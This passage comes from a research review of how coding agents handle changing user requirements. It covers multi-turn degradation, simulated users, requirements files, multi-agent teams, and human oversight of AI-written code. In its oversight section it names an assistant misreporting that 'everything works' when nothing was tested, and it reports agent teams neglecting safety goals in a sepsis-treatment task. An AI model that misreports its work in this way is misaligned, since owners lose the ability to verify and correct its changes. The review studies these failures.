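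The rise of 15 points may reflect a change in the sample rather than progress. The number of sessions tripled, and the number of repositories grew from about 200 to 707. *Vibe coding*, in which the agent writes virtually all the committed code, rose from under 20% of sessions in February to more than half in recent months. In the April release, 59.0% of agent-written code survived in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 38.2% when the developer and the agent both contributed. More vibe coding therefore raises the average even if agents write no better code than before.

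This shift can't explain the whole rise. If every session in the April release had been vibe-coded, its rates would have given 59.0%, slightly below the September figure. But the new repositories and users may differ from the old ones in other ways that affect survival, and nobody has compared the same developers on similar work at both times.

Other measures worsened. Pushback and interruptions together rose from 44% of turns to 50.2%, and the share of sessions rated 50 or higher fell from 90% to 87.5%. Within the revised dataset, however, the pushback rate stayed roughly stable from January to September. The increase between releases therefore probably comes from changes in which sessions the researchers included or how they classified them, which could also explain part of the rise in survival.

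### What simulated users miss

Researchers can't just rerun recorded sessions with a newer model. If the original user complained that the agent committed code too early, the complaint makes no sense when the new agent hasn't done so. Many benchmarks therefore have a language model play the user. Their results may not apply to real work if the simulated user asks for the wrong things or asks at the wrong time.

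In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from recorded sessions. For each session, language models listed what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what led them to raise or drop each request. For the expense tracker, the list might include JSON reports, alphabetical order for categories, and the fact that the user asked for JSON only after another program failed to open the CSV file. After each turn by the new agent, the simulator checks which of these conditions hold and writes the next message in the user's style.

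The researchers tested this simulator and three others on 89 real sessions. One agent repeated actions the real user had objected to, and another avoided them. With a realistic simulated user, the second agent should complete more of the work with fewer messages. It won 66.3% of comparisons when SWE-WhatIf simulated the user, and between 50.6% and 55.6% with the other simulators. Chance would give 50%. Even with the best simulator, the agent that the real user would presumably have preferred often failed to win.

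The next table shows the percentage of each simulator's replays that contained certain mistakes. The first simulator was given only a list of goals. The second plays the terse colleague from SWE-INTERACT (Raghavendra et al.), and the third comes from *SWE-Together* (2026), another benchmark based on recordings.

| Simulated user | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Failed to step in | Left out a request |
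|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of goals | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

A simulated user who asks for something too early makes refinement easier, because the agent learns of the requirement before writing code that conflicts with it. If the simulated user fails to step in, the agent appears to need less correction than a person would give it. *SWE-Together* found that annotators couldn't reliably tell its simulated sessions from real ones, yet in almost every replay its simulator let the agent carry on at some point where the real user had intervened. Kim and colleagues were comparing their own system with its rivals, and a language model labelled the mistakes, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

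Sixteen users of coding agents also read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulator kept insisting on something they would have let go.

The replays still give some evidence about recent models. On 58 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the users' goals and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 65.1%, after an average of 6.4 and 6.7 user messages respectively. The sessions were harder than average in one respect, because the researchers chose only those in which the real user had pushed back at least once. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened along the way, but fourth on the 23 where some requests did. Each model attempted each task only once, so the rankings could easily change. Even so, they are a reason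 not to judge an agent's skill at refinement by how well it carries out a fixed list of requirements.

Unlike most people, Kim and colleagues' simulated users also read every tool call and its result, accept anything to which the original user didn't object, and never think of a new request. They act only through messages, whereas real users also edit the files themselves. *SWE-Touch* (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. Its experiment inserted faulty user edits that conflicted with the task while an agent was working. The conflicting code was still there at the end of 63.3% of the failed runs. An agent has some reason to leave a user's code alone, because most people edit a file on purpose. It might be better to point out the conflict and ask, but a benchmark whose users only send messages can't test whether agents do this.

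## Why do the failures happen?

Recordings of real sessions show what goes wrong, but rarely why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of a conversation and keep the rest the same. Four explanations are common: models commit to an answer too early, long or cluttered conversations mislead them, training rewards the wrong habits, and users leave out too much. These could all be true, but experiments support some much better than others.

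### Answering before the request is complete

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call *shards*. In one instruction, the user asks for a Python function, `below_zero`, that reports whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. In the split version, the user first asks only for the function, then explains in later messages that the input is a list of transactions, that the balance starts at zero, and what the function should return.

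GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left. Each model was also tested with the original instruction in one message, and with all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. Comparing these two tests shows whether the rewording itself made the task harder.

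The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, table captions and summaries. When the pieces of an instruction arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%. When the pieces arrived together in a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the drop overall, though it matters more for code. According to the published scores, the models averaged 72.1% on Python functions with the original instruction, 65.6% with the list and 50.6% over several turns. About 30% of the drop in Python scores therefore appeared even when the model got everything at once.

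Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which let the researchers separate two ways of getting worse. If *S* is the set of ten scores, each from 0 to 100, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*.

Suppose a model always solves nine out of ten instructions and never solves the tenth. Its average score and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. When the instructions arrive in pieces, its average falls to 60. This could happen in two ways. The model might lose the ability to solve three of the instructions, so that it always solves six and never solves the other four. Its aptitude would then fall to 60, and its unreliability would stay at 0. Or it might still be able to solve all nine, but each in only six or seven attempts out of ten. Its aptitude would then stay at 90, and its unreliability would rise to 90.

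The models mostly became less reliable rather than less capable. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, and good and bad attempts at the same instruction differed by an average of 50 points. This is why Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributes the drop in performance largely to early answers. On the Python and maths tasks, models that gave their first complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that first did so in the last fifth. Models also built on what they had already written. Correct programs were 27% longer after a conversation than after a single complete instruction, probably because parts of earlier guesses stayed in the code.

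The comparison of early and late answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so a correct first answer always came in the last turn. If the researchers measured lateness relative to the number of turns that actually took place, every correct first answer would count as late, and late answers would look better even if waiting did not improve accuracy.

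The drop is well established, and newer models still show it. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of task on five models. Scores fell by 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 22.4 points for the much smaller Qwen3-14B, with the other three models in between.

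Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own replies cause the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate the last one. This raised scores by an average of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). Repeating the word to match each original reply's length worked about as well, so the content of the old replies mattered more than their length.

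The average combines a 22.3-point gain on calls to software tools with a 13.3-point drop on Python functions, where four of the five models did worse. One possible reason for the drop is that the earlier replies contained a useful draft of the program, although the researchers didn't test this. Relying on an earlier answer can do harm, but it seems to help more often in short programming tasks.

A single bad reply can mislead a model. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations where models had done worse over several turns and removed one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one removal improved the result. Because they tried about six removals per conversation, some of those improvements were probably luck. But in a control with Qwen3-14B, removing a reply raised scores by 8.5 points more than regenerating the later replies with nothing removed.

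### Long conversations and old mistakes

Length can't explain the drop that Laban and colleagues found. According to the 2026 version of their paper, all the tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fit within 8,000. A coding agent's transcript can grow far longer.

Long histories and frequent summarising can both make an agent less successful, and a user can't solve both problems by changing the size of the context window. *No Reset* (2026) tested agents on a series of software tasks in one continuous session. Expanding the window to keep up to 900,000 tokens of history lowered success by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On another set of tasks, a limit of 32,000 tokens forced the harness to summarise often, which lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

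The content of a long conversation may matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), five small models had to find one value among other text. Neutral filler hardly affected four of them, which stayed at least 97% accurate with up to 4,000 tokens. Statements in the same format as the correct one lowered accuracy much more at the same length. In the expense tracker's transcript, an old request for CSV reports competes with the newer request for JSON, while a long discussion of colours doesn't. The question isn't settled, because *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer inputs lowered performance even when the added text was blank space.

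A coding agent's transcript also fills up with test results from before its latest edit. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) tested the effect of such results by giving a 14-billion-parameter model programs that were already correct, together with test output. The model broke 4 of 135 programs when the output was current and 34 when it was outdated. It broke 17 in the control condition, so the outdated output probably explains only part of the difference.

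A model's own mistakes can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models carrying out a long series of simple steps made more errors when the conversation contained their earlier errors. Telling them to check their work didn't fully solve this, but *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, however, the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Being misled by earlier mistakes and guessing at missing requirements may therefore be separate problems.

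The evidence that models program worse after seeing their own failures comes mainly from small models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were less likely to fix a program when they saw their failed attempt than when they started over. Their new attempts stayed too close to the failed one. At 7 billion parameters, the difference disappeared.

With a stronger model, a record of the failure may even help. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used gpt-5.4-mini to retry 181 failed repairs of real Python bugs. Without a record of the failure, retries passed the tests that exposed the bug 29.8% of the time. With some record, the pass rate was 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Agents that had seen the earlier test results also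 failed more of the other tests, which suggests that they focused on the reported failure at the expense of the rest of the program.

A long session also gives an agent more chances to fail, even if the transcript does no harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the effect of more steps from the effect of more text by varying the number of dependent steps in a task, from 2 to 32, and the amount of text around them. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36%. Extra text didn't detectably change this rate. Cutting the context down made the decline steeper, at about 50% per doubling, and the odds still fell when all the steps were in one prompt. The tasks were business decisions, so the rates may differ for code, but the results suggest that long sessions can fail for reasons other than the transcript.

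### What training rewards

Models may learn to answer early during training. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) argues that standard training rewards each reply by itself, which encourages models to give a complete answer before the user has supplied the details.

Researchers tested whether further training could remove the habit in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models first learned from examples to wait or ask when information was missing. Each model then learned from a copy of itself. The copy saw the whole problem in one message, and the model learned to match the copy's final answer after receiving the same problem in pieces.

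Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5% on maths problems given in one message and 44.7% on problems spread over several turns. Learning to wait raised the multi-turn score to 55.6%, and the full training raised it to 71.7%. Across the five models, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. Four methods that left the model unchanged, such as an instruction to wait for all the information, helped little or made things worse.

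These models could evidently solve the problems already, but a habit that training can change interfered. That doesn't show that ordinary training created the habit, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. Chen and colleagues also didn't test programming, although a little extra training improved the models' database queries and tool calls. Their simulated users never changed their minds, except in a small trial where the users corrected false information and accuracy stayed about the same.

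Some direct evidence supports the claim that rewarding models for passing tests teaches them bad habits, but only for over-editing. When Zhan and colleagues trained three models with a reward based on tests alone, the precision of the models' edits fell. Two broader ideas remain untested. Yang and colleagues suspect that training teaches agents to finish tasks but rarely teaches them to stop, and Tang and colleagues suspect that it favours working code over the user's constraints. Researchers could test each idea by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and rewarding only one copy for stopping when told to, or for keeping to the constraints.

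### What users leave out

Users are partly responsible, because they often omit details even when they know them. In one study cited by Laban and colleagues, people had a complete instruction in front of them to convey to a model through a chat, and they revealed all of it only 34% of the time. The owner of the expense tracker may not even know yet whether a refund should count as negative spending, so their request for a monthly report can't include that detail.

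An assistant can ask for missing information, but models seldom do. A study that Laban and colleagues cite found that people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. Ambig-SWE, a benchmark from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, removed information from real software problems and let agents question a simulated user. Agents solved more problems when they obtained the missing information, but they had trouble noticing that a request was incomplete. A general warning helped little. When Laban and colleagues told models that the conversation would probably be incomplete and take several turns, scores rose by only about 1%.

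Feng and colleagues tried to work out how much an assistant could reasonably anticipate. In their FeatureLoop tasks, the user adds 147 groups of requirements after the first request. Of these, 85 depended on information or discoveries that weren't available earlier. Another 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported, but the earlier messages determined the exact behaviour in only 16 of them. An assistant that built the other 26 early would have had to guess the details.

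Underspecified requests therefore explain why users have to come back, but not every failure that follows. When the user supplied information that had been unavailable before, agents implemented the new behaviour correctly on the first response in 77.3% of cases. In the other 22.7%, the first response was wrong even though the user had supplied the missing information.

### Why did staged requests help in one study and hurt in another?

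Laban and colleagues found that splitting a task lowered scores, but agents in FeatureLoop did better when requests arrived in stages. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Laban and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First message | A goal without the details needed to meet it | A first piece of working behaviour |
| Later messages | Missing details of the same answer | More behaviour for the same program |
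| Size of task | Usually one short answer | Changes to an existing project |
| Tools | None | Reading files, editing and running code |
| Models | 15, from 2024 and 2025 | 12, from July to September 2026 |
| Effect of splitting | Scores fell by 39% | Success rose from 40.3% to 51.6% |

Newer models can't fully explain the difference in results. GPT-5.6 Luna still lost 13.7 points when Li and colleagues gave it tasks in Laban's format, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same generation, did better with staged requests in FeatureLoop.

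Tools can't fully explain the failures either. Running code helps an agent find its mistakes, but FeatureLoop's agents had the same tools when they received everything at once. In Raghavendra and colleagues' SWE-INTERACT, agents with tools did much worse when the requirements arrived gradually.

The content of each message probably matters most. In Laban's format, the owner of the expense tracker might ask for yearly totals and only later mention that the year starts in April. Any program the assistant writes after the first message is likely to be wrong, and the assistant has to change it after the second. In FeatureLoop's format, the owner would first ask for monthly totals, then for a chart of them. The monthly totals can be correct before the second request and stay correct after it.

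A small test by Laban and colleagues supports this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither model did noticeably worse than when it received the whole document at once. The models could translate each new part without changing the earlier ones. FeatureLoop's tasks are less separable, because new features have to work with old ones, but each stage still gives the agent something it can finish.

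Task size also helps explain why staging raised scores rather than leaving them unchanged. The best models in Laban's experiment solved more than 95% of the Python functions from a single message, so splitting the instructions across several messages could hardly have helped. FeatureLoop's complete specifications were much harder. Agents that received them in stages could concentrate on one part at a time, and each new request showed them that something was still missing.

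No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time. Researchers could test the effect of message content by giving the same agents the same FeatureLoop tasks, once in complete stages and once in fragments that make sense only together. If message content is the main cause, the agents should succeed less often with the fragments.

### A limit of the model or of the system?

Suppose the expense tracker's assistant writes a CSV report after the user has asked for JSON instead. The harness may have dropped the newer request during compaction, or the model may have received it and followed the older one anyway. Researchers can tell these causes apart by keeping the model fixed and changing the text it receives.

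Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o on four of their tasks. The model scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces of a task in one message and 59.1% when it received them over several turns. In a third version, the user ended the multi-turn conversation by restating every piece, told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gave it one more attempt. This raised the multi-turn score to 76.6%.

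Restating the requirements recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 points that GPT-4o had lost. The other 14.3 points stayed lost even though the latest message to the model contained every requirement, so the earlier conversation must have interfered. A harness could avoid this loss too, by starting a new conversation with only the list of requirements. The only points that a system cannot gain just by reorganising the text are the 9.1 that the model missed when it got every requirement in one message.

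By this measure, most of GPT-4o's losses came from how the system presented the task. But the simulated user had a correct list of requirements from the beginning, while a real harness would have to compile one. If the harness uses the same model for this, a limitation of the model becomes a problem again. None of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study, including one that ran GPT-6 Astra, produced an exactly correct account of the current requirements.

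The effect of length also needs careful testing, because longer sessions usually involve harder work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving a model the same tasks with controlled amounts of added text, and running each length several times so that ordinary variation doesn't look like an effect. A harness that selects text better might help if success falls as the text grows, but not if the model fails at every length.

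The clearest sign of a limit in the model is a failure that persists when the model has a short, correct set of instructions and the current files. Zhou and colleagues' agents came close to this condition. They received only the relevant rules and still broke many of them. Automatic checks and retries made the agents comply more often, so a better system could partly compensate for such a limit.

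## Does dividing the work among modules or agents help?

If a better system can partly make up for a model's weaknesses, an assistant built from several parts might refine programs better than a monolithic one. Dutta and colleagues built HAI-Co2 this way, but they changed too many things at once to show which ones helped.

Three changes are easy to confuse because products often combine them. The expense tracker's developer could keep the active requirements in a file outside the conversation and replace "CSV" with "JSON" there when the owner changes their mind. The developer could also have the harness run tests after every edit, or give the parser, the storage module and the reports to three separate model instances. Each change can be made without the others, so a single model can work from a requirements file.

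### Keeping the requirements in a file

*GitHarness* (2026) describes how stored requirements could work when users keep changing their minds. The system stores the current goal and constraints separately from the work done so far. After each message, it has to work out the full current requirements, find an earlier version of the work (not necessarily the latest) that is compatible with them, and update only the affected parts. If a user tries JSON for a week and then writes "go back to CSV", the system can start from the last CSV version.

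The strongest evidence for this change comes from Wang and colleagues' handover experiment, in which agents preserved earlier requirements far more often when they had a correct list of the final ones. But in a real project, a person or a model has to write that list and keep it correct.

Many developers now try *spec-driven development*, in which developers or agents write specification files that guide the coding. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found such files in 73,030 public repositories, almost all added in 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for spec-driven development. Practitioners reported that agents were more reliable but that the work required more planning and review. Many put implementation details in the files, which may help an agent but makes the files go out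 of date sooner. If someone rewrites the report module, for example, a line that names the sorting function may become wrong, while "Sort categories alphabetically" still applies.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that repositories with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.183) and less complex code (−0.206). Both correlations are weak, and they may exist because careful teams write both better specifications and better code.

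Once the requirements are in a file, the user can also clear the conversation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rewriting the settled decisions as one specification that explicitly replaces earlier proposals, then restarting from it. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested fresh starts on three hard tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours and was improving only slowly, two agents continued from its code. One resumed the old conversation, and the other started with an empty one and cleared it every three hours.

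The fresh sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons but ended clearly higher in only one. In that comparison, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests.

However, in *A-ProS* (2026), clearing the conversation between attempts lowered the share of problems that GPT-5 and DeepSeek solved together from 40.4% to 29.8%. The results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues' fresh sessions had access to notes and a manual as well as the code, so clearing the conversation removed less information.

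### When the stored record is out of date

Agents can also use a *code index*, a database that records where each function is and which other functions it calls. The index saves them from rereading every file, but it may lag behind changes to the files.

Suppose an agent renames the tracker's `month_total` to `total_for_month`, updates its caller, and immediately queries the index about the caller. The answer may show the new code, which calls `total_for_month`, beside a stored record of a call to `month_total`. No version of the program contained this combination, and the agent may try to repair a call that isn't broken. Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, argues that such an answer is more dangerous than a completely outdated one because the visible code looks current.

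Shi compared two settings of Codetrip, a code index that Shi develops. When Codetrip combined live files with its last saved index, it returned a mixed or invalid answer in 2 of 150 trials. When it used only one complete version of the project, it returned no such answers in 150 trials. That difference could easily be due to chance. Both bad answers came within a millisecond of the edit, and correct ones were available less than a second later, probably before a language model would have sent its next query.

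Two other tools did much worse, each giving mixed answers in all 30 trials. One of them didn't refresh its index automatically in the tested setup, so its answers could stay wrong until someone manually rebuilt it. The experiment measured what the tools returned, not whether agents then wrote worse code.

### A rename tool that stores its scope

*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) presents CoRenameAgent, a plugin for a Java code editor that handles changes in which one rename implies others. Its three agents share a stored rule called the *Declared Scope*, which is smaller than a full specification. The rule is a pair ⟨*p*, *g*⟩, where *p* is a pattern of the form "old name → new name" and *g* is a guard that limits where the pattern applies.

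One example comes from Apache Flink, a data-processing system whose developers changed "join hints" to "query hints". They renamed 24 program elements, which affected 39 files. The tool handled the same change as follows:

1. The developer renames one element by hand. The scope agent infers the pattern "join → query" and leaves the guard empty, so the rule starts out broad.
2. The execution agent looks for matching names in the same file and suggests, for example, changing `initJoinHints` to `initQueryHints`. If the developer accepts, the editor's own rename command makes the change and updates every reference. The model never edits the code directly.
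3. The developer rejects a new name for the public method `getAllJoinHints`. The scope agent then adds a guard that excludes public methods, because renaming them could break other programs.
4. The replication agent looks for more files by tracing how the renamed elements connect to other code and by searching nearby folders for the old names. It found 61 files and kept 26. The execution agent then repeats its work in those files.

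The tool correctly renamed 19 of the 24 elements, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed six.

Bellur and colleagues then added the tool's parts to OpenAI's o4-mini one at a time and tested each version on 79 sets of renames. The precision and completeness scores in the table treat the original developers' renames as the required changes. *F*₁ combines the two scores as 2 × precision × completeness / (precision + completeness).

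| Version | Precision | Completeness | *F*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, in one file | 46% | 17% | 25% |
| With a search for other files | 11% | 64% | 19% |
| Also with the developer's yes or no | 20% | 63% | 30% |
| Also with a rule revised after rejections | 47% | 56% | 51.5% |

Each suggestion works as a yes-or-no clarifying question. Users' answers helped agents in Ambig-SWE, and the rename results suggest that an answer helps much more when the system turns it into a rule for later cases. Without such a rule, the tool can ask about one public method after another.

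The table doesn't show that three agents work better than one, because no version gave a single agent the same rule and the same answers. The comparison with ordinary coding agents was also uneven, because only CoRenameAgent had a simulated developer who accepted or rejected its suggestions by consulting the answer key. Even with this help, when both used the open-weight model Qwen3.6, CoRenameAgent's *F*₁ was only slightly higher than that of OpenCode, a general agent, on recent renames (41% against 37%) and slightly lower on an older set (44% against 46%). But CoRenameAgent used far fewer tokens, about 77,000 per task with o4-mini, compared with 339,000 for OpenCode.

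Twenty graduate students also used the tool on their own projects for a week. They accepted 91% of its suggestions and estimated that it saved them 30 minutes per session. The study had no comparison group, and the acceptance rate doesn't count renames that the tool missed. The students refined the scope only nine times in 201 sessions, so the part that helped most in the benchmark seldom mattered in their work.

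### One agent or several

The fairest test of extra agents compares them with a single agent at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues ran this test with Codex, where the main agent either could delegate to subagents or had to work alone. They used 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo asks for a Python library from a written specification. ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program to rebuild, without its source code, so the agent can compare its own program's output with the original's. Scores are the average percentage of hidden tests passed.

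| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |

At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The gains in the table are also uncertain, because two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. One task accounts for 2.5 points of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain.

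Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, partly because they checked more. On 16 such tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, delegation raised the average score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Instructing a single agent to try out the working program first and check every recorded behaviour before finishing raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. A few tasks account for much of the instruction's gain, since the median gain was only 1.3 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, delegation added 2.8 points and the instruction added nothing, possibly because the newer model already worked longer before stopping.

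Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found clearer gains for teams on ProgramBench, but the teams cost three to seven times as much as one agent, and the comparison did not match budgets. When workers only explored and planned while the lead agent wrote and checked the code, the team scored as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Cheap workers were useful as planners, but when they wrote code, the team did worse than the lead model alone. Letting agents message each other while they worked brought no improvement.

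Parallel coding is harder when nobody coordinates it. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each added a feature to their own copy of a project and could message each other before the researchers merged the copies. Teams running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise success. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. These models are about a year old, and a lead agent with access to all the files can avoid some of these mistakes.

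Extra agents may not help with reviewing either. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) compared 18 specialised reviewers with one prompt that covered all 18 subjects, both using GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Language models graded the comments in this and the paper's other comparisons. A larger share of the single prompt's comments were accurate (55.8% against 48.6%), and it used 1,610 tokens per review instead of 47,222. In another design, comments from several agents were accurate more often than comments from one (74.9% against 63.6%), but fewer of them asked for a useful change.

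### What gets lost in a handover

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect losses. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* = *g*(*C*) a message that an agent writes from that context. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

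where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the context it came from. If the tracker's main agent tells a subagent only to "write the JSON report", the subagent has no way to recover the rule about two decimal places.

The inequality limits what an ideal reader could learn, but models are far from ideal, so a short message may work better than a long transcript full of old requests. The argument also fails when a subagent reads files or runs programs that the main agent hasn't, because its report then contains new information. This probably explains why planners helped the teams Samway and colleagues studied.

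Dividing work among agents can also leave the connections between their parts unbuilt. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed. Of these tests, 69 required the libraries to access the interpreter's record of running functions, but no agent had built that connection.

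Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this *diffusion of responsibility* directly. One agent, or a manager with eight coders, had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each and could discharge the other 73 at $500 each. The average cost would be

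(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445,

so every program had to sacrifice one goal to some extent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's general ability doesn't predict how much a team will neglect.

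On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program, notice harmful results or try to fix them. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage across the models fell from 24 points to 4. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, partly because the language model that labelled the behaviours was given each run's outcome.

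Peer review and group chat didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The specification alone helped less consistently. The study covered only Claude models and tasks in which safety or ethics conflicted with business goals, but the same problem could affect ordinary requirements. For example, "no new libraries" applies to every module of the tracker, so an agent responsible only for the parser may leave that requirement to other agents.

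### Which change to make

For refinement, the evidence best supports storing the active requirements outside the conversation and automatically checking the code against them. The two work best together because an agent can break a rule it has read, and checks need a current list of requirements to avoid enforcing rules the user has withdrawn. Zhou and colleagues' agents satisfied more checks when the harness tested their work, and compiler errors helped GPT-5 mini repair incomplete changes.

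An agent that chooses its own checks can miss its own mistakes. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions that an agent is asked to follow from mechanisms it can't bypass. Lyu and colleagues describe a case where this difference mattered. While building a compiler, one agent added an error check that rejected every program with an import line. It then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs, and missed the fault. A fixed test with an import line would have caught it.

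The case for more model instances is weaker. They can explore in parallel and may be worth using on a hard task, but the coding benchmarks above gave agents a fixed goal, and no user changed it partway through. When the tracker's owner changes the goal, every extra agent also needs the update.

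## What do these limits mean for human oversight of AI-written code?

The owner of the expense tracker can't watch every step, whether one agent or several work on it. The owner gives instructions, looks at the diff and reads the assistant's account of what it did. This counts as oversight only if the owner can notice an unwanted change and stop or undo it before it does harm. That requires four conditions, and each failure of refinement weakens at least one of them.

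| Condition | Failures that weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions bind | Broken preferences, unrequested changes | The assistant adds a library despite the rule against it |
| Changed instructions take effect | Following old requirements, losing active ones | The yearly report is still in CSV after the switch to JSON |
| The diff shows what changed and why | Over-editing, tangled code, incomplete changes | The one-line fix for March is among 39 other edits |
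| The assistant's report is true | Misreporting | "Everything works", although nobody tried saving a record |

The owner controls the program when the assistant follows their instructions, including any changes to them. The owner can use the diff and the assistant's report to check whether it did, and so partly make up for a broken instruction. For example, if the assistant adds a library against instructions but reports it, the owner can ask for another solution.

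Suppose ten of every 100 changes break a requirement, and the owner spots half of these in the diff while the assistant independently reports half. Then 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 of them go unnoticed. If the diffs become too long to read, the number rises to five, and if the reports also become useless, to ten. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an assistant that has lost track of a rule can't report having broken it.

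A diff also lists only the lines that changed. A patient reader can find over-editing in it, but if the assistant renames `amount` everywhere except in the storage module, the diff won't show the omission. To catch it, the owner would need a search, a test that saves a record, or a report in which the assistant discloses it.

### What reviewers say has changed

In a company, a colleague usually reads the diff too. The developer proposes the changes to a shared program as a *pull request*, and in *code review* the colleague approves it, comments on it or asks for changes.

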